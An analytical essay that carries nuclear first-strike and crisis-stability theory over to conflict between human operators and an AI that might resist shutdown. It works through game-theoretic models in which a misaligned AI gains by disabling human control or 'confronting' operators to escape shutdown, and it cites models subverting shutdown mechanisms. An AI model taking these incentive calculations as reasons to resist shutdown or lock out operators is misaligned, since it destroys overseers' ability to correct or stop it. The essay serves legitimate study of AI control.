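# First-Strike Incentives Between Humans and an AI That Threatens Their Power to Shut It Down

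## The question and the nuclear idea behind it

A first-strike incentive is a reason to attack an opponent before the opponent can act. American strategists developed the idea in the 1950s, when they saw that nuclear forces vulnerable to surprise attack gave both superpowers a reason to strike first, even if neither wanted a war. Writers on artificial intelligence now raise a similar worry. People's last means of controlling an AI system is to shut it down, and they would lose it if the AI could block a shutdown. It is an open question whether people who still had this power but saw themselves losing it would shut systems down in haste, and whether an AI would move against them before they could.

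Suppose a company runs an AI agent that manages its servers and writes much of its software. The engineers find in a test that by next month the agent will have enough access to keep itself running after they order it to stop. They do not know whether it would, and it has never refused an order. But the access log shows that the agent has opened the test report. The engineers can switch the agent off today, but this would disrupt service for some weeks and they would have to explain the disruption to customers. If they wait, they will learn more about the agent but may lose the ability to switch it off. If the agent has a goal that a shutdown would defeat, it faces a similar choice. It could act now with poor odds, or wait for better odds and risk being switched off first. Each side can work out that the other is making this calculation.

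Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, argues that an AI with almost any definite objective has a reason to stay switched on, since it can do little for the objective once it is off. He therefore expects such systems to act preemptively to preserve themselves. This undermines the obvious safety policy of watching for a dangerous level of general capability and shutting the system down when it appears, because by then the system may already be able to prevent its shutdown. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) describes the resulting loop, in which people who suspect an AI of having reason to seize control may shut it down first, and an AI that foresees this has reason to avoid the shutdown.

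### Why vulnerable forces invite attack

In nuclear writing, a *first strike* is an attack meant to disable the opponent before it can act, and a *second-strike capability* is the ability to hit back after suffering one. Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at RAND, a think tank funded by the US Air Force, thought most commentators had missed the difference. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Wohlstetter (1958) argued that deterrence depends on the force that would survive a first strike. One journalist had written that ten American hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers would be enough to deter a Soviet Union with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter answered that even in hardened shelters at ten separate sites, each bomber would have about one chance in a million of surviving an attack by those missiles.

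The real bomber force was much larger but had the same weakness. *Strategic Stability* (Colby and Gerson, 2013) recounts how Wohlstetter's team found American bombers parked close together on overseas bases, near their fuel tanks. The team calculated that 120 Soviet atomic bombs could destroy 75 to 85 percent of the B-47s that the United States would move to those bases in preparation for war. RAND warned in a 1956 report that a sensibly planned surprise attack could prevent any sizable retaliation.

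A vulnerable force tempts both sides to strike first. The opponent can hope to win outright by doing so, and RAND's *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960* called a vulnerable Strategic Air Command (the American bomber force) "an urgent invitation." The owner may lose the force by holding it back, which creates *use-it-or-lose-it pressure*. President Eisenhower felt this pressure. He reasoned that bombers in the air could always turn around, but if the attack stayed on the ground "it might never get off." American war plans of the time relied on launching first if a Soviet attack seemed imminent, partly because the force was vulnerable and partly because Eisenhower meant to defend Western Europe by using nuclear weapons early. According to Colby and Gerson, each reason strengthened the other.

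The owner's temptation then gives the opponent one more thing to fear. Thomas Schelling, an economist new to nuclear strategy, asked in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958) whether two rational players who both prefer peace could drive each other into war this way. In his example, a householder goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would be glad if the burglar simply left, but either may shoot if he thinks the other is about to shoot in self-defense.

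Equally matched opponents can still have reason to attack first. Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, gives the example of equally matched gunfighters in a Western, who each have every reason to draw first. If both were sure of living long enough to shoot back with a steady aim, drawing first would gain them little. On his account, a balance is stable only when neither side can destroy the other's power to strike back. Such a balance has *crisis stability*, meaning that neither side gains by attacking first, even when it thinks conflict is likely. In a foreword to Colby and Gerson's book, Schelling traced the word "stability" to elementary physics, where an equilibrium is stable if it recovers from a disturbance. Wilson (2019), in *Keynes Goes Nuclear*, finds the model behind the concept in the Keynesian economics that Schelling had practiced as a young man. *Strategic Stability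 and Its Limits* observes that the wider term "strategic stability" never acquired a clear definition.

The rule led Schelling to the odd conclusion that missiles were comparatively safe if they could survive an attack and could destroy cities but not other missiles. He thought Americans might even be glad of Soviet missile submarines that they could not find. The dangerous weapons were good at destroying the other side's forces but unlikely to survive an attack. Both sides knew that such weapons were worth most if used early.

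### Shutdown as first strike and as retaliation

In the AI case, people don't know whether they face an enemy. The system may or may not be a *misaligned AI*, one that pursues goals in conflict with those of the people responsible for it. The human first strike is to shut the system down before it has resisted anything. The AI's first strike is to try to disable human control, for example by locking the operators out of the machines it runs on. To respond, people need *shutdown capacity*, the practical ability to stop, retrain or cut off an AI system, including after it has begun to resist.

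People have several means of doing this, and each can erode in its own way:

- Switching off ends the processes that run the model. It erodes if copies are running on machines that the operators do not know about or cannot reach.
- Retraining changes how the model behaves and leaves it in service. It erodes as models get better at recognizing training and behaving well only for as long as it lasts.
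- Cutting power or network access works from outside the software and so needs no cooperation from the AI. It erodes if the AI comes to run the power and network controls, or if the same data center also serves a hospital and nobody dares to pull the plug.
- Withdrawing a model closes customers' access to it. This works while the company holds the only copies. It erodes when the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) leak, and also when so many businesses depend on the model that the company cannot afford to take it away.

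Some of this erosion involves no hostile act, as when people grow dependent on a system because it is useful. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* adds a more remote possibility, that an AI might escape human shutdown by gradually moving the industry it needs off the planet, without ever trying to dominate people.

Wohlstetter listed six hurdles that a retaliatory force must clear, and they apply to shutdown with surprisingly little change. The force must be affordable and safe to keep ready in peacetime, and it must survive the attack. Someone must decide to use it and get the order through. It must then reach enemy territory, penetrate the defenses and destroy the target despite its shelters. Similarly, operators must be able to keep an off switch ready without constant accidental outages, and it must still work after tampering. Someone with the authority to use it must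 notice in time that it is needed. The command must then reach every machine involved, get past any obstacles the AI has created, and shut down the whole system rather than one copy. Shutdown fails if any one of the six hurdles is not cleared, and an annual drill in which a cooperative model stops on command tests very little of this.

So an off switch that works on a cooperative AI but fails on a resisting one is useful for a first strike and useless for a second, like the bombers parked beside their fuel. The engineers in the opening case will have such a switch by next month, and they are in a hurry more because of that than because of any misconduct by the agent.

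Another serious problem with the comparison is that shutdown cannot be designed only for retaliation. Nuclear planners could at least try to build weapons fit for retaliation but not for a first strike, such as a submarine missile too inaccurate to hit a hardened silo. A shutdown command stops an AI whether or not it has attacked its operators. If people protect their shutdown capacity well enough to survive an AI's first strike, they also keep the AI permanently exposed to theirs. Schelling noted the nuclear form of this problem, in which too great a capacity for surprise attack may induce the opponent to strike first for fear of losing its weapons. An AI is worse off than a nuclear power in this respect, because it cannot hit back after a complete shutdown unless it arranged something beforehand.

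Schelling's remedy was to make both sides' retaliatory forces secure. Here, that would mean giving the AI some protection against shutdown, which is what people fear. Securing only the human side would still help. Operators who know their switch will work next month can watch and wait, and an AI that expects them to wait has less reason to fear a sudden shutdown. But the AI's reassurance would then depend on people's intentions, since nothing would limit their ability to shut it down.

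### Preemptive and preventive attack

RAND's *Striking First* (2006) separates two motives for attacking first that are often confused. A *preemptive* attack rests on the belief that the opponent is about to attack. The standard example is Israel's 1967 strike on Egypt, which began the Six-Day War. A *preventive* attack responds to a less immediate danger, usually the prospect that the opponent will be stronger later. The classic case is Israel's 1981 raid on the Osirak nuclear facility in Iraq. According to RAND, the appeal of either kind of attack depends on how certain the threat is and how much the attacker gains by not letting the enemy choose the timing.

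If the engineers switch off the agent because of the access it will have next month, the shutdown is preventive. If they do it because a log shows the agent copying itself to an outside server tonight, the shutdown is preemptive. A preemptive shutdown requires a sign of an attack in progress, while a preventive one requires only a forecast of what the agent will be able to do, and that forecast can be the same for a harmless agent as for a dangerous one.

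A declining ability to shut down the AI also gives the two sides different motives. People are losing power, so they have a preventive reason to act. The philosopher Simon Goldstein derives a risk of war between humans and AI from this kind of power shift. The AI is gaining power, which by itself is a reason to wait, since its odds in a fight will be better next month than they are now. It has reason to hurry only if it expects people to act in the meantime, which makes its motive preemptive. However, if the engineers plan to replace the agent in the spring, or to install better controls, its position will get worse with time and it too has a preventive motive.

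### The hypothesis as two claims

The idea that eroding shutdown capacity creates first-strike pressure is therefore two claims, and the evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

The claim about human haste is that people who are losing their ability to shut an AI down have reason to do so earlier, and on weaker evidence of danger, than they would if that ability were secure. The claim about AI haste is that an AI that expects to be shut down has reason to move against human control earlier, and with worse odds of success, than it would if it expected people to hold off. "Haste" is a comparison in both claims and doesn't imply blame, since a hasty shutdown of an AI that really was misaligned would be a good decision.

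People may act hastily even when the AI does not, and the AI might be entirely indifferent to being switched off. This requires only that people see their power to shut it down slipping, cannot tell what it would do with its freedom, and can bear the losses from a shutdown. A company whose whole income comes from one model may well wait too long instead of acting too soon, however clearly it sees the danger.

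An AI can likewise act in haste when humans do not. Its operators might have no intention of shutting it down, but an AI that misread them could still act early. This claim requires more assumptions, however. The AI must have goals that a shutdown would defeat, expect to be shut down, and judge that a poor chance of success now is better than a good chance later, after accounting for the risk that the later chance never comes.

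The formal literature supports the first of these conditions better than the last. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models a misaligned agent that humans can shut down. It derives that, for almost all reward functions (the numerical goals such an agent maximizes), the best strategy is to avoid or prevent shutdown at some point. The result leaves the timing open, so an agent whose odds improved every week could wait a year before acting. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) challenges even the first condition, and argues that the existing formal and informal arguments for shutdown resistance need substantial further assumptions and evidence before they can support fears of catastrophe.

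*Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* cites a study in which some leading language models, placed in simple environments with an unfinished task, occasionally subverted the mechanism meant to shut them down. This is some experimental evidence that shutdown resistance occurs in practice. This result does not show whether models act sooner when they have more reason to expect a shutdown.

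## When fear of attack is enough to cause one

Both claims about haste assume that fear of being attacked can be reason enough to attack. In the case of the householder and the burglar, each further step of "he thinks I think" seems to add a little more reason to shoot. Schelling built several simple models to test whether it does.

### Whether fear can build on itself

He first tried to write the spiral as a series of probabilities. Side A estimates the chance that side B really wants to attack, then the chance that B thinks A wants to, then the chance that B thinks A thinks B wants to, and so on. A then combines these into one overall chance of attack. This fails because no rule generates the next term. Each term is a new guess about someone's state of mind, and a player can make only as many guesses as he has time and stamina for.

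Schelling gave each side a fixed chance of attacking when it should not, whether from irrationality, a mistake or a preference that the other side has misjudged. Both sides know both chances. In his example, peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, a simultaneous attack 0, and suffering a surprise attack −0.5. If each side has a 20 percent chance of attacking irrationally, a joint choice of peace is worth 0.64 to each. Attacking an opponent who has chosen peace is worth 0.4, so both choose peace. If B's chance rises to 80 percent while A's stays at 20 percent, attacking is worth 0.1 to A and choosing peace is worth −0.14, so A attacks. B knows this and attacks as well.

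Mutual fear adds nothing to the initial chance of irrational attack below the 50 percent threshold, but war is certain above it. Schelling got the same all-or-none result when he let the players move in turn, with each turn standing for one more round of "he thinks I think." If the householder and the burglar can both see that the initial danger is too small to make either shoot, neither has reason to fear that the other will shoot out of fear.

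Fear compounds if it acts directly on the chance of attack, without passing through a decision. A frightened man's finger tightens on the trigger whether or not he has decided to fire, and the other man sees this and grows more frightened too. Suppose each man starts with a 5 percent chance of firing and adds half of whatever chance he sees in the other. Their chances settle at 10 percent each. If each adds nine tenths of the other's chance instead, they settle at 50 percent, and if each adds all of it, they never settle. The multiplier in Keynesian economics follows the same arithmetic. Schelling thought that a government deciding by vote could behave the same way, since its members would have different thresholds for war and the outcome might depend on who was absent that day.

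Schelling's most useful example is the warning system, because the danger arises there without panic or politics. Radar operators can mistake a bomber for a seagull or the reverse, and with given equipment they can make one error rarer only by making the other more common. A government that grows more afraid of a surprise attack will tell its operators to act on weaker evidence. This raises the chance that it will "retaliate" against a seagull, which gives its opponent good reason to act on weaker evidence too. Each adjustment is sensible on its own, but together they put both sides in more danger. Schelling calculated that two sides equally prone to unprovoked attack would be better off with no warning systems than with identical ones. But an agreement to react more slowly would be hard to enforce, since neither side can inspect the standard of evidence the other will apply in an emergency.

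### The critical risk

Schelling's switch point of 50 percent came from his particular payoffs. The general version needs four payoffs for each side:

| | Opponent stays peaceful | Opponent attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Stay peaceful** | V (lasting peace) | S (suffering a surprise attack) |
| **Attack** | F (attacking first) | W (both attack) |

V includes all future years of the peace, with later years discounted. F is normally better than W, and W better than S, because of these three outcomes, a side does best when it catches its opponent unready and worst when it is caught unready itself.

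Suppose a side puts the chance of being attacked at q. If it attacks an opponent that would have stayed peaceful, it throws away V − F. If it waits for an opponent that attacks, it throws away W − S. It should therefore wait as long as (1 − q)(V − F) is larger than q(W − S). The two are equal when

q* = (V − F) / ((V − F) + (W − S)).

Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, called this threshold the *critical risk*. Above it, attacking first is the better choice. With Schelling's payoffs, the threshold is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5), which is his figure of 50 percent.

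Daniel Ellsberg, then an economist at RAND, used the formula to explain how deterrence can fail against an opponent that would much rather have peace. Most discussion of deterrence at the time was only about V − F, or whether the Soviet Union would lose by launching an unprovoked attack. Ellsberg pointed out that the Soviet Union might attack even if this loss was large, if it thought an American attack was likely enough and expected to fare much worse by receiving one than by launching one. If the critical risk was low, even a highly ambiguous warning could make an attack look rational, and every warning system occasionally produces such warnings.

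Making one side's forces vulnerable lowers both sides' critical risk. In an invented example, peace is worth 10 to each side and a simultaneous attack is worth 0. If both sides' forces can survive a surprise attack, attacking first is worth 2 and suffering an attack is worth −2, so each side's critical risk is 8/10, or 80 percent. If only A's forces are vulnerable, B gains more by striking first (7 instead of 2), and its critical risk drops to 60 percent. A loses more if it waits and is attacked (−7 instead of −2), and its critical risk drops to 53 percent. If both sides' forces are vulnerable, each side's critical risk is 30 percent.

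Ellsberg's example was a proposal to put American medium-range missiles at fixed, unprotected sites in Europe. Soviet forces could destroy such missiles in a well-planned attack, so the missiles would hardly make a Soviet first strike less attractive, although they looked like an addition to deterrence. But they would do great harm if the Americans fired first. The Soviet Union would thus have had more to lose by waiting and the United States more to gain by striking, so both critical risks would have fallen. Submarines and hardened missiles had the opposite effect, provided they did not also make an American first strike much stronger. If an opponent expects to do no better by striking than by waiting, even when it is about to be attacked, W − S is zero and its critical risk is 100 percent.

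The formula also covers preventive motives. A side that expects peace to become worse for it has a lower V, and so a lower critical risk, even if neither side's forces have changed yet.

### Peace between sides that judge slightly differently

A side can use the critical risk to decide what to do once it has estimated the danger, but not to form that estimate. If each side's danger consists mainly of the other's fear, the two estimates depend on each other, so one has to solve for both together. Ellsberg suggested in a footnote, without working it out, that Schelling's reciprocal fear matters most when both critical risks are low.

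*Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2008) analyzes when fear of attack is enough to cause one. In its model, two groups repeatedly choose between peace and attack, and the first attack by either ends the peace for good. Each group has two possible motives to attack. The *predatory incentive*, F − V, is what a group gains by attacking an opponent that would have stayed peaceful. The *preemptive incentive*, W − S, is what it gains by attacking rather than waiting when the opponent attacks.

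When both groups know all the payoffs, and know that the other knows them, only the predatory incentive matters. Peace can last if F is no greater than V for either side. How much a side would lose in a surprise attack makes no difference, because in a peaceful equilibrium nobody expects one.

Chassang and Padró i Miquel then make one small change. The value of peace varies from period to period, and each group sees it through its own slightly inaccurate estimate. A group whose estimate is very low attacks whatever it expects of the other. A group with a somewhat higher estimate would keep the peace if it could count on the other to do so, but it has to allow for the chance that the other's estimate came out lower and fell in the range where groups attack. That may be enough to make it attack too, which extends the range, and a group with a still better estimate now has to worry. The process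 stops at some cutoff, and making the estimates more accurate does not remove its effect. Even when errors become vanishingly small, peace survives only if

(V − F) for side A × (V − F) for side B > (W − S) for side A × (W − S) for side B,

with V greater than F for both. So fear can compound between rational players after all. Schelling's players escaped it because he let them see the same numbers and know that they were seeing the same numbers.

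The product rule is Ellsberg's critical risk in another form. Write a for V − F and b for W − S on each side, so that each critical risk is a / (a + b). The two critical risks add up to more than one if A's is greater than one minus B's, that is, if

a(A) / (a(A) + b(A)) > b(B) / (a(B) + b(B)).

Multiply out, cancel the term that appears on both sides, and what remains is a(A) × a(B) > b(A) × b(B). *Peace survives small differences of judgment when the two critical risks sum to more than one.*

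The number one has an intuitive explanation. When A's estimate falls exactly on its cutoff, A is undecided, so it must think the chance that B attacks equals A's own critical risk. The same is true of B when it is undecided. If the errors are symmetric, these two chances add up to one, because whatever chance A gives to B's estimate being below B's cutoff, B gives the complementary chance to A's estimate being below A's cutoff. In the symmetric case, each undecided side thinks the other has a 50 percent chance of attacking, so it needs a critical risk above 50 percent to hold back.

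In the invented example, the sum is 1.6 when both forces are secure and 1.13 when one is vulnerable, so peace survives in both cases. When both are vulnerable, the sum is 0.6 and peace fails, even though each side values peace at 10 and a successful surprise attack at only 7. With Schelling's own payoffs, the sum is exactly 1, so the slightest improvement in the prospects of a surprise attack would lead his players to war.

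Peace is possible when the condition holds, but mutual attack also remains an equilibrium, since a side that is sure of being attacked should always attack. The players also cannot talk, bargain or make commitments, although real adversaries often do all three. A first-strike advantage does not by itself rule out peace. Every peaceful case in Chassang and Padró i Miquel's model includes such an advantage, and Powell (1989), in *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age*, identifies four general conditions under which a game is completely stable even though striking first carries an advantage.

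### More weapons, and unequal ones

The usual argument for deterrence is that more destructive weapons make war worse and therefore rarer. This holds in Chassang and Padró i Miquel's model with full information, where F falls if both sides add weapons, and so does the temptation to attack. Once fear counts, how fast S falls also matters. Weapons that hurt the victim of a surprise attack much more than the attacker reduce greed but increase fear, and the second effect can be larger. The following made-up numbers show the pattern for two equally armed sides, with peace worth 10 to each.

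| Weapons on both sides | F | W | S | V − F | W − S | Critical risk of each side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 4 | 1 | −1 | 6 | 2 | 75% |
| Intermediate | 3 | −1 | −9 | 7 | 8 | 47% |
| Very destructive | −10 | −11 | −12 | 20 | 1 | 95% |

Every form of war gets worse from one row to the next, but peace fails only in the middle row. In the last row, war is so ruinous that it hardly matters who strikes first, so there is little reason to preempt. Chassang and Padró i Miquel use this to reconcile two common beliefs, that nuclear weapons helped stop the Cold War from becoming a direct war and that semi-automatic rifles contribute to civil wars in Africa. This reading is plausible, but their paper shows only that one model can produce both patterns and does not test the model against data on either.

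They also find that unequal strength can help keep the peace by reducing fear on both sides, although with full information it is always bad for peace because the stronger side is more tempted to attack. The strong side will win whether or not it moves first, so it has little reason to hurry, and the weak side will lose either way, so a surprise attack would gain it almost nothing. If one of the two vulnerable forces above, whose critical risks summed to only 0.6, became overwhelmingly strong, attacking first might be worth 8 to it, a simultaneous attack 7 and suffering an attack 6, while the weak side would get −6, −7 and −8. The critical risks would then be 67 and 94 percent, and peace would hold.

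This works only while the strong side still prefers peace. If the weaker side loses the last weapons that could inflict serious damage on an attacker, F for the strong side might rise from 8 to 11, above the 10 that peace is worth. Fear is then no longer a motive for war, but greed is enough to start one. Chassang and Padró i Miquel therefore reject giving one side all the force, because the weaker side must still be able to deter an attack.

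A more direct way to try to reduce fear is to give the frightened side better protection. *Defensive Weapons and Defensive Alliances* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2008) examines this for defenses such as a missile shield. A shield softens a surprise attack, which reduces its owner's reason to preempt, but it also softens retaliation, which gives its owner more to gain by attacking. The first effect applies only to the opening round of a war, while the second lasts for all later rounds, so between patient players the shield usually does more harm than good. It can still help if it is far more useful to the victim of a surprise attack than to a side already fighting.

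An alliance that helps a country only if someone else attacks it first avoids this problem, because it raises S without helping a country that starts a war. But the ally has to be able to tell who started it. If it can't, the alliance has the same drawback as a shield. An off switch that works equally well against a peaceful AI and a hostile one has this drawback in a worse form.

The same authors apply this logic to peacekeeping. With full information, a promise to intervene late makes war more tempting, since it cuts short the punishment an attacker would suffer. When fear of attack matters, the promise also limits the victim's losses and can make preemption less urgent. It helps most in wars where the victim of the first attack falls steadily further behind. If victims can recover and hit back, a late intervention may be worse than no intervention.

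### When fear breeds retreat

So far the best answer to an attack has been to attack as well, and this is also true of the *stag hunt*. Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* applies this game to states that have no authority above them to enforce agreements. In Rousseau's original story, hunters can trap a stag and all eat well if everyone stays at his post. If one runs off after a rabbit, the others go hungry, so a hunter who doubts his companions does better to catch a rabbit himself. Nobody wants to defect from a loyal group, because V is greater than F, but doubt can make everyone defect, because W is greater than S.

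In *chicken*, two drivers speed toward each other and the first to swerve loses face. Each wants to keep going if the other will swerve, so F is greater than V. But a crash is worse than humiliation, so S is greater than W. Fear now discourages attack, because the more certain a driver is that the other will keep going, the more reason he has to swerve. The formula for the critical risk still gives the point of indifference, but a side should now attack when the danger is below that point.

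In a *prisoner's dilemma*, F is greater than V and W is greater than S, so each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does. Each therefore has reason to attack even if it doesn't fear being attacked. The legal scholar Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein model the conflict between humans and a misaligned AI this way.

In a stag hunt, a side can make itself safer by reassuring its opponent, but in chicken, reassurance encourages the opponent to press on. In *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, Baliga and Sjöström (2019) ask what determines which game two opponents are in. In their model, two sides each hold part of a disputed territory, and each can leave things alone or send its army to seize more. If only one sends its army, the other may concede or fight, and if both do, they fight. Each side knows how great a burden sending its army would be for itself, but can only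 guess the other's.

When a fight would do fairly little damage and moving first gives a large military advantage, the game resembles a stag hunt. Some governments would send the army no matter what they expected the other side to do. Slightly less aggressive governments move too, because they fear they are facing one of these. Their willingness to move then leads even less aggressive governments to do the same, which Baliga and Sjöström call a "hawkish cascade." When a fight would do great damage, or moving first gives no advantage, the game resembles chicken.

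A larger first-mover advantage raises both the gain from surprising a peaceful opponent and the loss from being surprised, so it does not obviously favor the stag hunt. Baliga and Sjöström find that it does. They assume that a side minds losing a piece of its own territory more than it enjoys gaining a piece of equal size, so the fear of loss outweighs the hope of gain. If the territory were worth little unless one side held all of it, as with a holy site, the hope of gain would be stronger and the game would become chicken.

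In the model, a larger first-mover advantage never makes conflict less likely. Making conflict more harmful at first makes it more likely, because each side expects the other to concede more to avoid a fight, and so has more to gain from a challenge. Further increases in harm make both sides more cautious only once the other side would already give up everything.

The result for costly conflicts depends on the victim of an attack being able to concede, which a surprise attack may not allow. Baliga and Sjöström say in a footnote that if players feared attacks would lead automatically to war, a high cost of conflict and a large first-mover advantage could together produce the stag hunt instead. This exception covers the case of most interest here, in which the first move disables the opponent. Someone who finds an army on his land can decide to let it stay, but he no longer has a choice if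 the attack has already destroyed his forces. In that case, one should not count on the horror of the outcome to make both sides back off.

A strong advantage for the attacker may be less bad than a moderate one. Bressler, Trager and Dafoe accept in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* that offensive advantage makes preemption and war more likely. But they find that war then tends to be short, decisive and fought with fewer arms, and that the winner no longer has to pay for an arms race. States do best when defense is much stronger than offense. They do worst when neither is much stronger, because they arm heavily to keep the peace and fight long wars if that fails. These results average over two states with equal prospects, one of which the war eliminates, so they don't show how bad war is for a side that expects to lose.

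### How vulnerability lowers the bar

The payoffs so far have taken the outcome of a first strike as given. In practice a first strike is a gamble on whether it will disarm the opponent. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, gives a simple formula for how large the prize must be to justify the gamble. Let π be the chance that the strike disarms the opponent, D the damage the attacker suffers if it fails, and I the cost of making it. The attacker wins the prize with probability π and suffers the damage with probability 1 − π. If waiting is worth nothing either way, the strike breaks even when the prize is

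V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π.

This V* is the value of what an attacker hopes to win, as distinct from V, the value of peace. If I is 1 and D is 100, a strike with a one-in-ten chance of disarming the opponent requires a prize worth 910. At even odds the prize need only be worth 102, and at nine chances in ten about 12. The required prize falls because the attacker is less likely to suffer retaliation, though retaliation would be equally terrible in all three cases.

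Tan contrasts the nuclear formula with a race between two developers of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across all cognitive tasks). In that race, a misaligned system would ruin both developers no matter which of them deployed it. The damage is in the payoffs for both waiting and going ahead, so it cancels out and deters neither developer. In a nuclear standoff, waiting avoids the damage, so a larger D helps deter an attack. Under the formula, though, even a large D deters little once the opponent's forces are vulnerable, because the attacker multiplies it by a small chance of failure.

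The assumption that waiting is worth nothing leaves out the fear of being attacked. Suppose instead that waiting carries a one-in-ten chance of an attack that would bring a loss of 100, for an expected loss of 10. Striking is then the better choice if its expected value is above −10, rather than above zero. If the strike has a one-in-ten chance of disarming the other side, the prize needed to justify it falls from 910 to 810, which would change few decisions. If the chance is nine in ten, the prize needed falls from about 12 to about 1.

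## Models of humans facing a misaligned AI

The formal models of conflict between people and a misaligned AI all reach pessimistic conclusions, some because a side fears being attacked and others because a side would gain by attacking a peaceful opponent.

### A conflict that needs no fear

Salib and Goldstein (2026) begin *AI Rights for Human Safety* with current law, under which an AI system is the property of the company that built it, and the company may delete or retrain it whenever it likes. They expect companies to do so even when a system is only partly misaligned, because an AI that shares 40 percent of its owner's goals is worth much less than a replacement that shares 80 percent. If the AI resists, police and governments will side with the owner. The AI therefore has to take into account everyone who might intervene, possibly all of humanity.

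Salib and Goldstein limit their argument to AI of what they call moderate power. People can reliably control a weaker system, however much its goals conflict with theirs, and a far stronger one could overpower them at almost no risk to itself. An AI between these extremes has some chance of escaping human control but could lose everything by trying. Salib and Goldstein think this middle range is wide and may include even some superintelligent systems.

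In Salib and Goldstein's game, each side chooses once between attacking the other and ignoring it. An attack is anything that keeps the other side from pursuing its goals. For humans, this includes shutting down, retraining or totally controlling the AI. Salib and Goldstein assume that whoever attacks will use full force, since a partly defeated opponent could recover and strike back. The first number in each cell is the payoff to humans.

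| | AI attacks | AI ignores |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1000, 1000 | 5000, 0 |
| **Humans ignore** | 0, 5000 | 3000, 3000 |

These payoffs rest on four assumptions. A successful attacker gets the resources that the loser would have used. Every attack destroys some of the resources at stake. Attacking is better than having to defend. Two attacks destroy more than one does. Salib and Goldstein say that only the relationship between the payoffs matters, not their exact size.

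The game is a prisoner's dilemma, because attacking raises a side's payoff from 3000 to 5000 if the other side is peaceful, and from 0 to 1000 if the other side attacks. Fear of being attacked weakens the incentive to attack, since the gain is 2000 against a peaceful opponent but only 1000 against a hostile one. The predicted outcome is war, but the game does not show that reciprocal fear would cause it.

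A better off switch would not preserve peace in this model. Suppose people could still shut the AI down half the time after it attacked by surprise, so that a surprise attack was worth 2500 to the AI instead of 5000. The AI would then prefer keeping the peace to breaking it. But people would still gain by attacking the AI, and an AI that expects an attack does better to fight.

People gain so much partly because the definition of an attack includes ordinary supervision, such as a company keeping its AI locked down and working on the company's own projects. The rest of the gain comes from treating humanity as one player. The case for shutting down a partly misaligned AI is based on the company's profits, but Salib and Goldstein point out that most of the risk falls on other people. A government that had to weigh the profit against the risk might value a surprise shutdown at much less than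 5000.

The prediction depends on the payoff for attacking a peaceful opponent being larger than 3000, the payoff for peace. Salib and Goldstein lower the attack payoff to 3999 at one point, for a different purpose, and the dilemma survives. If it drops to 2500 for both sides, peace becomes an equilibrium, because a side that attacks a peaceful opponent gets 500 less than it would from peace. But a side that waits while its opponent attacks still gets 1000 less than if it had attacked too, so the critical risk is 500 / (500 + 1000), or one third. In this use-it-or-lose-it case, a side that sees more than a one-in-three chance of attack should strike first, even though it would rather have peace. The two sides' critical risks add up to two thirds, well below the total of 1 that peace needs to survive small differences of judgment.

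With the other payoffs unchanged, that kind of peace is possible only if a surprise attack is worth less than 2000. Salib and Goldstein's fourth assumption rules this out, because it requires a one-sided attack to leave a larger total than the 2000 left by a mutual attack. Under their numbers, the result is therefore either a war of greed or a fragile peace. This is partly because they happened to choose round figures. If peace were worth 4000 to each side and a surprise attack 2500, the critical risk would be 60 percent and peace could survive.

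Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that the right model might be an assurance game (another name for the stag hunt) or chicken. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest of these to escape. That is a good reason to test a remedy on it, but not evidence that people and AI will face one. Their remedy, giving AI systems contract and property rights, would turn the game into a stag hunt, in which, they write, "uncertainty produces all the danger."

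The table also doesn't model time, so it cannot show whether either side would act early. In a footnote, Salib and Goldstein say that neither side should wait too long if the first mover has a strong advantage, but that a side gains by taking time to plan if it is sure of keeping the advantage. An AI whose position improves every month might be sure of keeping it, unless people are likely to shut the AI down in the meantime.

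### An AI at constant risk of shutdown

Denis Saklakov's *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* quantifies that risk. In this model, an AI earns a reward r at every time step for doing its job. Its discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, measures how much it values future rewards. With γ at 0.99, a reward is worth one percent less for each step the AI waits. As long as people stay in control, they permanently shut the AI down with probability p at each step. The AI can end this risk by "confronting" them, which always succeeds but subtracts a one-time amount C from its total reward.

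An AI that never confronts anyone has a (1 − p)^t chance of still running after t steps. Its expected reward is therefore

r + γ(1 − p)r + γ²(1 − p)²r + … = r / (1 − γ(1 − p)).

An AI that confronts people at once earns nothing on the first step and pays C, but then collects its reward forever. This is worth −C + γr / (1 − γ). Saklakov calls the difference between the two values the confrontation incentive, Δ:

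Δ = −C + γr / (1 − γ) − r / (1 − γ(1 − p)).

If r is 1, confrontation pays whenever it costs less than

γ / (1 − γ) − 1 / (1 − γ(1 − p)).

With γ at 0.99 and p at 0.01, this threshold is 99 − 50.25 = 48.75. The AI would give up almost 49 steps' worth of reward to escape a one percent risk of shutdown at each step. The threshold is this high because even a small risk, repeated at every step, cuts the value of the AI's future from 100 to about 50. A less patient AI would give up much less. With γ at 0.9 and a ten percent risk, the threshold is about 3.7. With γ at 0.5 and a 50 percent risk, the AI would not confront people even if it lost only the first step's reward by doing so, because that reward is worth more to it than removing the risk of shutdown afterward.

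Unlike in Salib and Goldstein's table, the AI's only motive for confronting people in Saklakov's model is to avoid being shut down. It takes none of their resources and gains nothing else from defeating them. If people never shut the AI down, p is zero and Δ is −C − r, so confronting them is a pure loss. Saklakov therefore isolates the motive that matters most to the claim about AI haste.

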